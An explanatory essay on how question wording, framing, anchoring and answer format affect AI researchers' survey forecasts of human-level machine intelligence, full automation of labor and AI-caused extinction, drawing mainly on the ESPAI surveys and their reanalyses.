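# Do alarming or utopian framings of AI shift expert probability estimates?

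## What counts as a shift in an expert's estimate

The public often hears about the future of AI through numbers from expert surveys, such as the year by which machines will match humans or the percentage chance that AI will wipe humanity out. The research group AI Impacts runs one such survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers had to say in how many years HLMI would be 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others had to give the probability of HLMI by certain future years,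 and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

The experts received one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. How much the gap in their estimates matters to someone relying on the survey depends on what kind of change it is.

### Reports, biases and updates

An expert may give a new number because she is reporting the same belief differently, because something irrelevant influenced her answer, or because she has learned something.

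Reporting alone can change an expert's apparent estimate, as another survey shows. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey, since 2025. One question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of recent AI progress. The institute's report at first presented the answers as the experts' own probability of rapid progress. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the two differ. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it does not. Her probability that the panel will pick "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she is asked what share of panelists will pick it, her best answer is about 35% if the researchers penalize squared errors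 and about 20% if they penalize absolute ones, though her view of AI is the same in every case. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one panelist admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

An estimate is biased when it is influenced by something that has no bearing on whether the event will happen. Answers to the two HLMI questions seem likely to show such a bias. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, explains that an ideal forecaster would have a single curve in mind giving the probability of HLMI by every future year. Her answers would be consistent whether she was asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. On every forecasting question in that survey, researchers' answers differed between the two forms. The survey's organizers found no clear guidance on which form produces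 more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. Something has gone wrong in at least one group, but the discrepancy doesn't show which. Many experts may also have no such curve in mind until someone asks for it, which would make it hard to distinguish misreporting a belief from forming a biased one. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings, and lists this among the survey's most serious limitations.

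Some responses to wording are sensible, however. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that speakers do not choose their words at random. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a new treatment, rather than that 15% die, is probably comparing it with something worse, so a patient who thinks better of the treatment for that reason is responding to real information. In an experiment, the wording is assigned at random and carries no such information, but participants usually don't know that and may take the phrasing of a question as a hint about what the researchers consider normal.

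### How far evidence should move an expert

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of a warranted update. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the risk is real than if it is not. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then meets evidence that is twice as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Her odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Equally strong evidence against the risk would instead lower her odds to 1 to 38, a probability of about 2.6%. To get from 5% to 50%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19.

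Suppose a colleague, also at 5%, reads the same material but already knew everything in it. Her 5% already takes it into account, so the likelihood ratio for her is 1 and she should stay at 5%. If she also moves to 9.5%, she has counted the evidence twice. The same shift is a warranted update in the first expert and a bias in the second, and we can't tell which is which from their estimates alone.

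A gifted speaker could probably make an alarming or hopeful case about AI whether or not it were true, so the tone of a talk is weak evidence. Facts and arguments that the listener had not yet considered can be stronger evidence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk on extinction risk from AI, and also asked how much of the argument each person had already encountered. Eight of the ten self-described experts gave the same answer both times. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this if they already knew the arguments, though ten people is a very small sample.

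New evidence sometimes appears while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP round that opened on April 20, 2026 and included questions about a benchmark that measures how long a software task AI can complete. On May 8, while the round was still open, METR, which maintains the benchmark, added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gave panelists who answered after that date a reason to forecast differently from those who had already responded.

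### Framing, anchoring and their relatives

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same event or quantity in different words. For example, passengers show a framing effect if they think better of a rail company when it announces that 90% of its trains run on time than when it announces that 10% run late.

Anchoring is the influence of a number seen earlier on a later numerical estimate. Someone who has just walked past a $6,000 sofa will tend to guess a higher price for the next sofa than someone who has just passed one for $300. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes two leading theories. In the first, people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. In the second, the anchor distorts the scale, so a large number feels larger after a small one. If scale distortion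 were the only cause, anchors would change how people report a belief but not the belief itself. The experiment in *Anchoring without scale distortion* is evidence against that, because the anchors still influenced estimates when twelve other questions on the same scale came between the anchor and the estimate.

People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. For example, if two neighbors have read the same motorcycle accident figures, the one who loves his motorcycle rates riding as safer than the one who hates the noise does.

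Narrative exposure covers reading or hearing a story, scenario or argument about the future before giving an estimate. For example, a passenger might watch a film about a shipwreck and have to guess the next morning how likely her ferry is to sink. Exposure may have a good or bad effect on an estimate. If the film was a documentary about the ferry company's missed inspections, she ought to revise her guess.

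Answer format is the form in which people must give a probability, such as a percentage, "1 in X" odds, a slider, or a set of ranges. A traveler estimating the chance that an airline will lose her suitcase might type 1 into a box marked "%", yet write 2,000 on a form that begins "1 in". The probability in her first answer is twenty times as high as in her second. The two HLMI questions differ in a related way. A fixed-years question asks for the probability that something happens by a given year, as when a homeowner asks a builder how likely the kitchen is to be ready by 2028. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which something reaches a given probability, as when the homeowner asks by what year the builder is 50% sure the kitchen will be ready.

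The word "framing" is ambiguous here, because psychologists often reserve it for equivalent descriptions in terms of gains and losses. That usage goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) that people reverse their preferences when the same problem is worded differently. In their best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people choose a program that will certainly save 200 over a gamble, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as one under which 400 will die. Communication scholars use the word more loosely. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar distinguish equivalence framing, which presents logically equivalent information in different ways, from emphasis framing, which changes the content of the message, and complain that the field has never settled on a definition.

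AI surveys use the term "framing effect" for almost any change of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, applies it to the gap of many decades between forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only insofar as the two phrases refer to the same event, and they note that the questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them. This caution seems right, because a consistent expert may be right to give different answers if the two wordings describe different events.

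### How researchers measure a shift

The cleanest method is to write several versions of a question and randomly assign each participant to one. ESPAI does this, giving each participant either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout. With hundreds of people in each group, differences in knowledge and temperament roughly cancel out, so the wording is the likely cause of any gap between the groups' answers. The method can't identify which individuals would have answered differently if they had seen another version.

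To find out whose estimates change, researchers have to survey the same people before and after a talk or text. Other things can also explain a change, such as news that breaks between the two surveys. Some people drop out. Of roughly 180 people in the Harvard audience, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both answers for only 89. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researcher or speaker wants to hear, which is called a demand effect. At Harvard, Soares gave the talk, Kestin moderated the discussion, and the two wrote up the results. They acknowledge that listeners may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous polling only partly removes it.

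Estimates can also change because of the answer scale. Epstein (2025) analyzed three panel surveys in which a total of 3,427 people answered the same questions twice. Second answers tended to move away from whichever end of the scale the first answer was closer to, by more than random error or regression to the mean could explain. Many AI researchers put the risk of extinction near the bottom of the scale. If they behave like Epstein's respondents, some would give a higher number the second time even after reading something unrelated to AI.

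A comparison group helps separate the effect of a framing from other causes of a changed estimate. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read one of several briefing packets, and answered again. One packet, labeled "Doomsday", consisted of articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could detectably shift opinion. Drift and outside news should affect the readers of every packet about equally, so comparing packets removes their effects. The comparison cannot fully remove a demand effect, because readers of the Doomsday packet can guess which way their answers are expected to move.

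Whether a shift shows up can depend on the summary statistic. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw ESPAI answers on how many years remain until a 50% chance of HLMI. The median was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 because a small number of respondents entered enormous figures. Grace and colleagues report 17 years rather than 20 for the same group, probably because they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. While a few extreme answers can distort a mean, a median can hide a real change among a minority of experts. If ten experts all say 5% and a lecture then moves two of them to 40%, the mean rises to 12% but the median stays at 5%.

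Researchers can also express the same shift as a difference or a ratio. The second HLMI answer is 17 years later than the first, or twice as far away. Zhang and colleagues, who put similar questions to researchers in 2019, used a ratio in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reporting that the fixed-probabilities wording produced timelines 57% shorter. The gap can also be expressed as a difference in probability. In Adamczewski's raw data, the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question put it at 50%.

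The choice between percentage points and odds matters a great deal for small probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves an expert from 5% to 9.5%, a rise of 4.5 percentage points, but moves her colleague from 50% to 67%, a rise of 17. Measured in points, the colleague seems far more impressionable, although both responded to the evidence in the same way. Averaging probabilities can also hide large changes in small estimates. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters at 1% and 10%, whose mean is 5.5%. If the first cuts her estimate to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, though he would trust it only where such extreme answers deserve to be taken at face value. Coarse answer ranges hide changes as well. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges, one of which ran from 5% to 20%, so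 an expert who moved from 5% to 9.5% would have ticked the same box twice.

### Whose estimates

AI researchers know the technology but are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents. Superforecasters are generalists with top accuracy records on earlier short-range questions, but they may know little about machine learning. Most experiments on emotion and arbitrary anchors come from outside AI, where the closest available substitutes for AI experts are professionals judging matters in their own fields. Policymakers belong on the list because they act on other people's estimates, whether or not they make forecasts themselves.

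Much of the research on persuasion relies on members of the public, who are much easier to recruit than experts but start from different estimates. In the 2026 LEAP round, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The public's answers can also be far more scattered. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), answers to one question asking for a year had a standard deviation of 118 years among AI researchers and 433 among the public, enough for a handful of people to shift the mean by decades.

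Grace and colleagues suspect that researchers' quantitative training makes them less sensitive to how a question presents small probabilities. This is a conjecture, and quantitative training may not make people less susceptible to a vivid story. Even without bias, a newcomer's estimate should usually shift more than a specialist's, because someone hearing the main arguments about AI risk for the first time has more to learn from them than someone who has argued over them for years.

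## Asking AI researchers when machines will match humans

ESPAI surveys AI researchers and assigns its question wordings at random, so it is also an experiment. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each of the first three rounds, researchers gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability. They also gave much later dates for the automation of every occupation than of every task.

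### From three answers to one date

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Participants received $50 or an equivalent reward for about 16 minutes' work. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports the 2024 results, and its full title ends with "sooner than we thought". The dates forecast in 2023 are therefore no longer the latest, but they come from a larger sample, and Adamczewski has examined the individual answers behind them.

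Each respondent to a timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 because an earlier round did so by mistake, and the organizers kept 40 so that the rounds would stay comparable.

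Three pairs give no probability for most years, so the analysts fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. The curve rises smoothly from zero toward 100%, and its shape depends on two numbers, which the analysts choose to minimize the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers. They then average everyone's curves at each year and find the year when the average reaches 50%.

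The 2047 figure is the year in which the average of 1,714 curves crosses 50%, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as a median estimate. The typical researcher's own date may be different. If only two people took the survey, and one person's curve gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 while the other's gave it 10%, the average would be 50% and 2047 would become the headline date, even though neither of them thinks the odds are even by that year.

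Before this stage, the analysts discarded 555 answers in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell as time passed, which is impossible. They also discarded 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to 100, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere in the survey and had probably misunderstood the question. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Adamczewski objects that a gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers. In one case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he used flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed. The fitting method is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps between question versions.

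### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, the 17-year forecast for HLMI came from the 875 researchers who answered the fixed-probabilities question, and the 34-year forecast came from the 837 who answered the fixed-years question. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that fixed-years questions also produced later dates among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers answered the questions while the organizers were preparing the 2016 survey.

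The 17-year gap is large compared with other differences the survey reports. The combined HLMI forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

A simple model shows how different the two forecasts are. Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. If it is 50% likely by year *m*, the probability that it has arrived by year *t* is

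P(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

The chance of arrival is about 4% a year with *m* = 17 and about 2% a year with *m* = 34. The table compares both curves with the average answers that Adamczewski reports for the fixed-years group.

| Years after the survey | Model with 50% by year 17 | Model with 50% by year 34 | Average fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 56% | 33% | 35% |
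| 40 | 80% | 56% | 55% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% | not asked |

No one could coherently believe the estimates in both the second and third columns. Each group had more than 800 randomly assigned researchers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why one date is twice as distant as the other.

The doubling also appears in the raw answers, before curve fitting. The median researcher in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, while the median researcher in the fixed-years group gave it a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40.

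The effect doesn't depend on the vagueness of "every task" either. ESPAI also asked when machines could replace retail salespeople, a familiar job. The median answer to the fixed-years question was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of researchers gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

Why this happens is unclear. Most respondents had probably not worked out a forecast beforehand, since only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. People who have to come up with an answer in a minute or two may be influenced by how the question is worded. If asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely, they may imagine that it will happen and look for a date, whereas if asked how likely it is within 10 years, they may think of reasons why 10 years is too soon. This is speculation, but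 it would explain why the two groups lean in opposite directions.

AI researchers don't respond to every change of wording. In the same survey, 1,329 of them said how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference to their answers.

### Every task or every occupation

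The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are very similar, except that HLMI refers to tasks and FAOL to occupations. For both, respondents are told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it.

The combined forecast of the 1,714 researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. For the 774 asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the equivalent date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up any job, so FAOL should arrive before HLMI, at the same time, or at most shortly afterwards. Instead, the forecasts were 69 years apart. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey, so it isn't a fluke of one round.

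Measuring the gap in years exaggerates it. Adamczewski found that a large group of researchers put the probability of FAOL by 2080 near 0% and another large group put it near 100%, with the same split for 2100. The average of such answers rises so slowly over time that a modest difference in probability becomes a difference of many decades. When he recalculated the average by the original method, it passed 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843.

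Comparing probabilities for the same year is more informative. Researchers who answered fixed-years questions gave, on average, a 35% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 12% chance of FAOL, so the estimate for HLMI was still almost three times as high.

One explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. We can check how much this could account for. Suppose researchers regard HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and the instruction causes the whole gap. FAOL could arrive either with or without a disruption, so its probability must be at least as large as the part that comes from undisrupted science:

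P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI if no disruption)

The exact 20-year averages are 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to put the chance of no major disruption to science within 20 years at no more than 12.3/34.7, or about 35%, which makes disruption at least 65% likely. The 10-year averages, 6.0% and 18.3%, would require a 67% chance of disruption within 10 years. The calculation is rough because it treats group averages as one person's beliefs. Even so, it would be surprising if AI researchers were this pessimistic about science, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

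The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before respondents answered the FAOL question, they estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. So they had just thought about a job they considered especially hard to automate. People asked about HLMI had no such prompt, and some may have pictured a typical task when they should have pictured the hardest one.

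If so, the HLMI date is too early by the researchers' own estimates, and other answers in the survey are some evidence of this. The combined forecasts put HLMI 24 years away, but they put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away. In the survey's ranking of milestones by date, the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers also comes after HLMI. A machine that could do every task could do all of these things, so none of them should come later than HLMI. The mathematics example is weak by itself, since only about 250 people gave estimates for each task and a three-year difference could easily be chance.

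Respondents may also have thought the two questions were about different things. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen, based on their experience testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

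Researchers asked when a machine could install the wiring in a new house put it 17 years away, well before HLMI, so physical work alone evidently doesn't push their forecasts into the next century. The explanation about adoption is harder to dismiss, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and an economy could take decades to change after the technology is ready.

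We can't determine from ESPAI how much each explanation contributes, because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, instructions and preceding questions. An experiment could separate these effects by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions on occupations, and others about HLMI with them. For now, calling the whole gap a framing effect is an overstatement, although a researcher who followed both definitions exactly would struggle to justify answers 69 years apart.

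The choice between the two questions has a large effect on what the public hears. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date.

### Which timing format deserves more trust

ESPAI gives its two timing formats equal weight, so if one is badly biased, half of that bias ends up in the headline date. It would help to know whether the gap between the formats appears in other surveys, and whether either is more accurate on questions with known answers.

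*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* checks the first point. In May 2024, its research team asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. They drew the researchers from the same six publication venues as ESPAI and randomly assigned each participant one of the two formats. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats in the year when the probability reached 50% (*p* = .882).

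This is a real failure to find the ESPAI effect, though the raw answers are less clear-cut. AI researchers asked for probabilities by fixed years gave median answers of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those asked for the years matching fixed probabilities gave medians of 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The two formats roughly agree about the near future, but by 2100 the researchers who supplied years are much more confident than those who supplied probabilities, as in ESPAI.

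This difference may have arisen because respondents to the fixed-probabilities question could not answer "never", a restriction the research team acknowledges. When asked separately, a quarter of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't accurately name a year when it becomes 90% likely, so any year they enter will overstate their confidence that it will happen. ESPAI accepted "never", so this restriction can't explain its gap.

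The surveys differ in other ways that might matter. Respondents to ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question give a number of years from now, while those in the subjective experience survey gave calendar years. The subjective experience survey also had much smaller groups of researchers, roughly 250 per format, and its test of the formats appears to have combined researchers with the public. The effect may therefore depend on the topic or on details of the form, and it is too early to assume that it applies to expert forecasts in general.

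The most relevant experiment on forecast quality comes from outside AI. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared two formats among 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble on a date in the near future. In the quantile format, which closely resembles a fixed-probabilities question, participants gave the values that they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. This is similar to a fixed-years question, except that the ranges don't overlap and the answers must add up to 100%.

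The quantile format measured forecasting skill more reliably than the probability format. Participants answered the same questions in the first and last surveys, switching formats between them. The correlation between their accuracy in the two surveys was .58 for quantile forecasts and .26 for probability forecasts. Accuracy in the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in later accuracy for the quantile format and 17% for the probability format.

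This is a limited point in favor of fixed-probabilities questions, because a question format could reliably identify the better forecasters while making everyone's dates too early. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. The researchers scored the two formats with different formulas, and in their simulations, quirks in the scores for the probability format explained part of the difference in reliability.

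The quantile format was also harder to understand. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and more signs of confusion with it. Some people entered their five values in reverse order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve. AI researchers are probably less prone to such mistakes, but they still make some, as the answers that ESPAI's analysts had to discard show.

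Older comparisons of accuracy disagree. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on estimating how materials move through an economy, reviews a few experiments on this choice. In one, experts came closer to the observed frequencies when they divided the range of possible values themselves than when they assigned probabilities to ranges fixed in advance. Another checked forecasts against 345 historical data points and found the opposite. The paper concludes that neither method has proved better.

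Recent AI progress is only weak evidence in favor of fixed-probabilities questions, the format that produces earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. But when progress is surprisingly fast, any format that pushes people toward earlier dates will look accurate, even if there is no good reason for the shift.

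ESPAI could provide a better test. Its organizers asked about 39 specific tasks in both formats, and researchers expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. As the predicted dates pass, the organizers could score the two groups on the same tasks. They would need to include both tasks that became feasible early and tasks that became feasible late, to see whether one format helps people tell them apart.

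Adamczewski's reanalysis summarizes the answers in a way that depends less on any one question. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median of the individual curves at each year instead of the mean, which puts the 50% point in 2073. He is confident that surveys should show how widely experts disagree, moderately confident about pooling the two questions, and very unsure whether the median is better than the mean.

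Adamczewski argues for pooling because readers will remember only one number, and if the survey offers two they will choose the one they like. That is a fair point about how people use surveys, but it doesn't make 2073 a better estimate. The FAOL answers deserve more weight if respondents gave later dates because they had thought about difficult jobs, and less if they had misread the question. Equal weighting is reasonable when we don't know which is true. Adamczewski also notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable, given how much it depends on the question.

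His more useful advice is to stop quoting a single year and say instead that the median expert thinks automating all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. These medians still hide wide disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

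## Asking AI researchers about human extinction

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the 2023 ESPAI, whose organizers asked about catastrophe in four ways. The answers varied less with the wording than the answers about timing did, but some of the differences are hard to justify.

### Four questions about catastrophe

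Every respondent received the overall-impact question. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the AI-advances version, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause this. In the loss-of-control version, they gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems will cause it. The 100-year version was the AI-advances version with a 100-year deadline. The table shows Grace and colleagues' results.

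| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone, although the headlines were. A researcher who answers 5% might be thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs. Katja Grace acknowledges this in her FAQ for AI Impacts. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and she suspects that "extinction" brings different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

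The deadline made little difference. The average estimate was 14.4% for a catastrophe within 100 years and 16.2% for the same catastrophe at any time. These averages are consistent, since the first event can't be more likely than the second, and the gap is small enough to be chance. It is also about what we should expect, because the researchers' combined forecast makes HLMI more likely than not by 2047, which would put most of the danger within the century. But the result would have been the same if respondents had overlooked the deadline.

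### Why loss of control should not score higher

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity. There are others. A group could use an AI system that it controls perfectly well to design a deadly virus, for instance. The probabilities should therefore add up like this:

P(AI causes catastrophe) = P(through loss of control) + P(in some other way)

With the two averages, the equation becomes 16.2% = 19.4% + P(in some other way), so the last term would have to be −3.2%, which is impossible for a probability. No individual researcher contradicted herself, because nobody saw both versions, but two large random groups should not differ in this direction.

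A year earlier, the loss-of-control version also had the higher median in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), even though it describes a narrower event. The organizers suggested that this could be noise or a result of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a picture already in mind.

Chance could reasonably explain the gap in 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions. Their average estimates differed by 4.8 percentage points, about 1.75 times the standard error (how much such a gap typically varies by chance). In the larger 2023 sample, the gap was 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, fewer than one survey in a hundred would produce a gap that large. The gap was also in the same direction in both years.

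The representativeness heuristic is a plausible explanation. The best-known story of AI ending badly is that machines escape human control, while the phrase "future AI advances" brings to mind nothing as specific. Naming a cause of extinction may also make extinction easier to imagine.

Some respondents may instead have misread the question. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a description of something that will happen. Respondents who took it that way would have estimated the probability of catastrophe given that control is lost, and they could consistently rate that higher than the probability of catastrophe from AI in general. The gap would then reflect a misunderstanding, and both groups would have the same beliefs about AI. ESPAI has no follow-up question that would distinguish between the two explanations.

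The median was 5% in the AI-advances group and 10% in the loss-of-control group, which makes the effect look bigger than it is. Respondents favor round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. In the AI-advances group 47% did so, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control group. The averages differ by a factor of 1.2, whereas the two ways of asking about HLMI produced dates that differed by a factor of two.

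### Extinction alone and extinction among other outcomes

Grace and colleagues consider the answers to the overall-impact question close to those about extinction. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or something similar. The medians support this, but the averages fit less well, at 16.2% for the AI-advances version and 9% for the overall-impact question.

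It is hard to make these two averages consistent. Suppose that extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as extremely bad. Then, if HLMI arrives, the chance that it leads to either one can be at most 9%. The overall chance of catastrophe from AI is a weighted average of the risk if HLMI arrives and the risk if it never does:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI)

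For the total to reach 16.2%, AI would have to be more dangerous if it never reached HLMI than if it did. If HLMI is 90% likely to arrive eventually, the risk from AI that falls short of it would have to be 81%. This calculation treats group averages as one person's beliefs, but it is hard to imagine many AI researchers holding that view.

One possible explanation is that some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A person who expects benevolent machines to run the world might count that as disempowerment and still consider the result good on balance.

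The format may also matter. In the overall-impact question, respondents saw flourishing and extinction side by side, and any probability they gave to one was unavailable for the other. Respondents to the AI-advances version saw only the catastrophe and had to think of the alternatives themselves. If this difference explains the lower average in the overall-impact question, then estimates of a terrible outcome fall when a hopeful one appears next to it. This is the closest ESPAI comes to comparing an alarming question with a balanced one, but the comparison isn't clean because the questions also differ in what they describe, whether they assume HLMI, and where they came in the survey.

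The organizers report no separate question about flourishing like the ones about extinction. Researchers gave an extremely good outcome, as one of five options, a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23%. Those estimates might well have been higher if flourishing had also had its own question.

### The charge of alarmism

Some of the researchers AI Impacts contacted thought the survey leaned toward alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their criticisms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being asked to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also argued that almost any answer to such questions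 could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer researchers to assess each risk carefully, and he doubts that many respondents did so.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, several of which support effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

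Grace's replies are mostly about who answered the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had no obvious reason to be keener to take part than others. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that in the worst case, where the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median for the extinction questions taken together would still be 5%.

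That calculation leaves out people like Dietterich, who look at the questions and never begin. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, adding them to the 2,704 who answered the overall-impact question would reduce the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. Even on this extreme assumption, the median would fall only to just under 5%.

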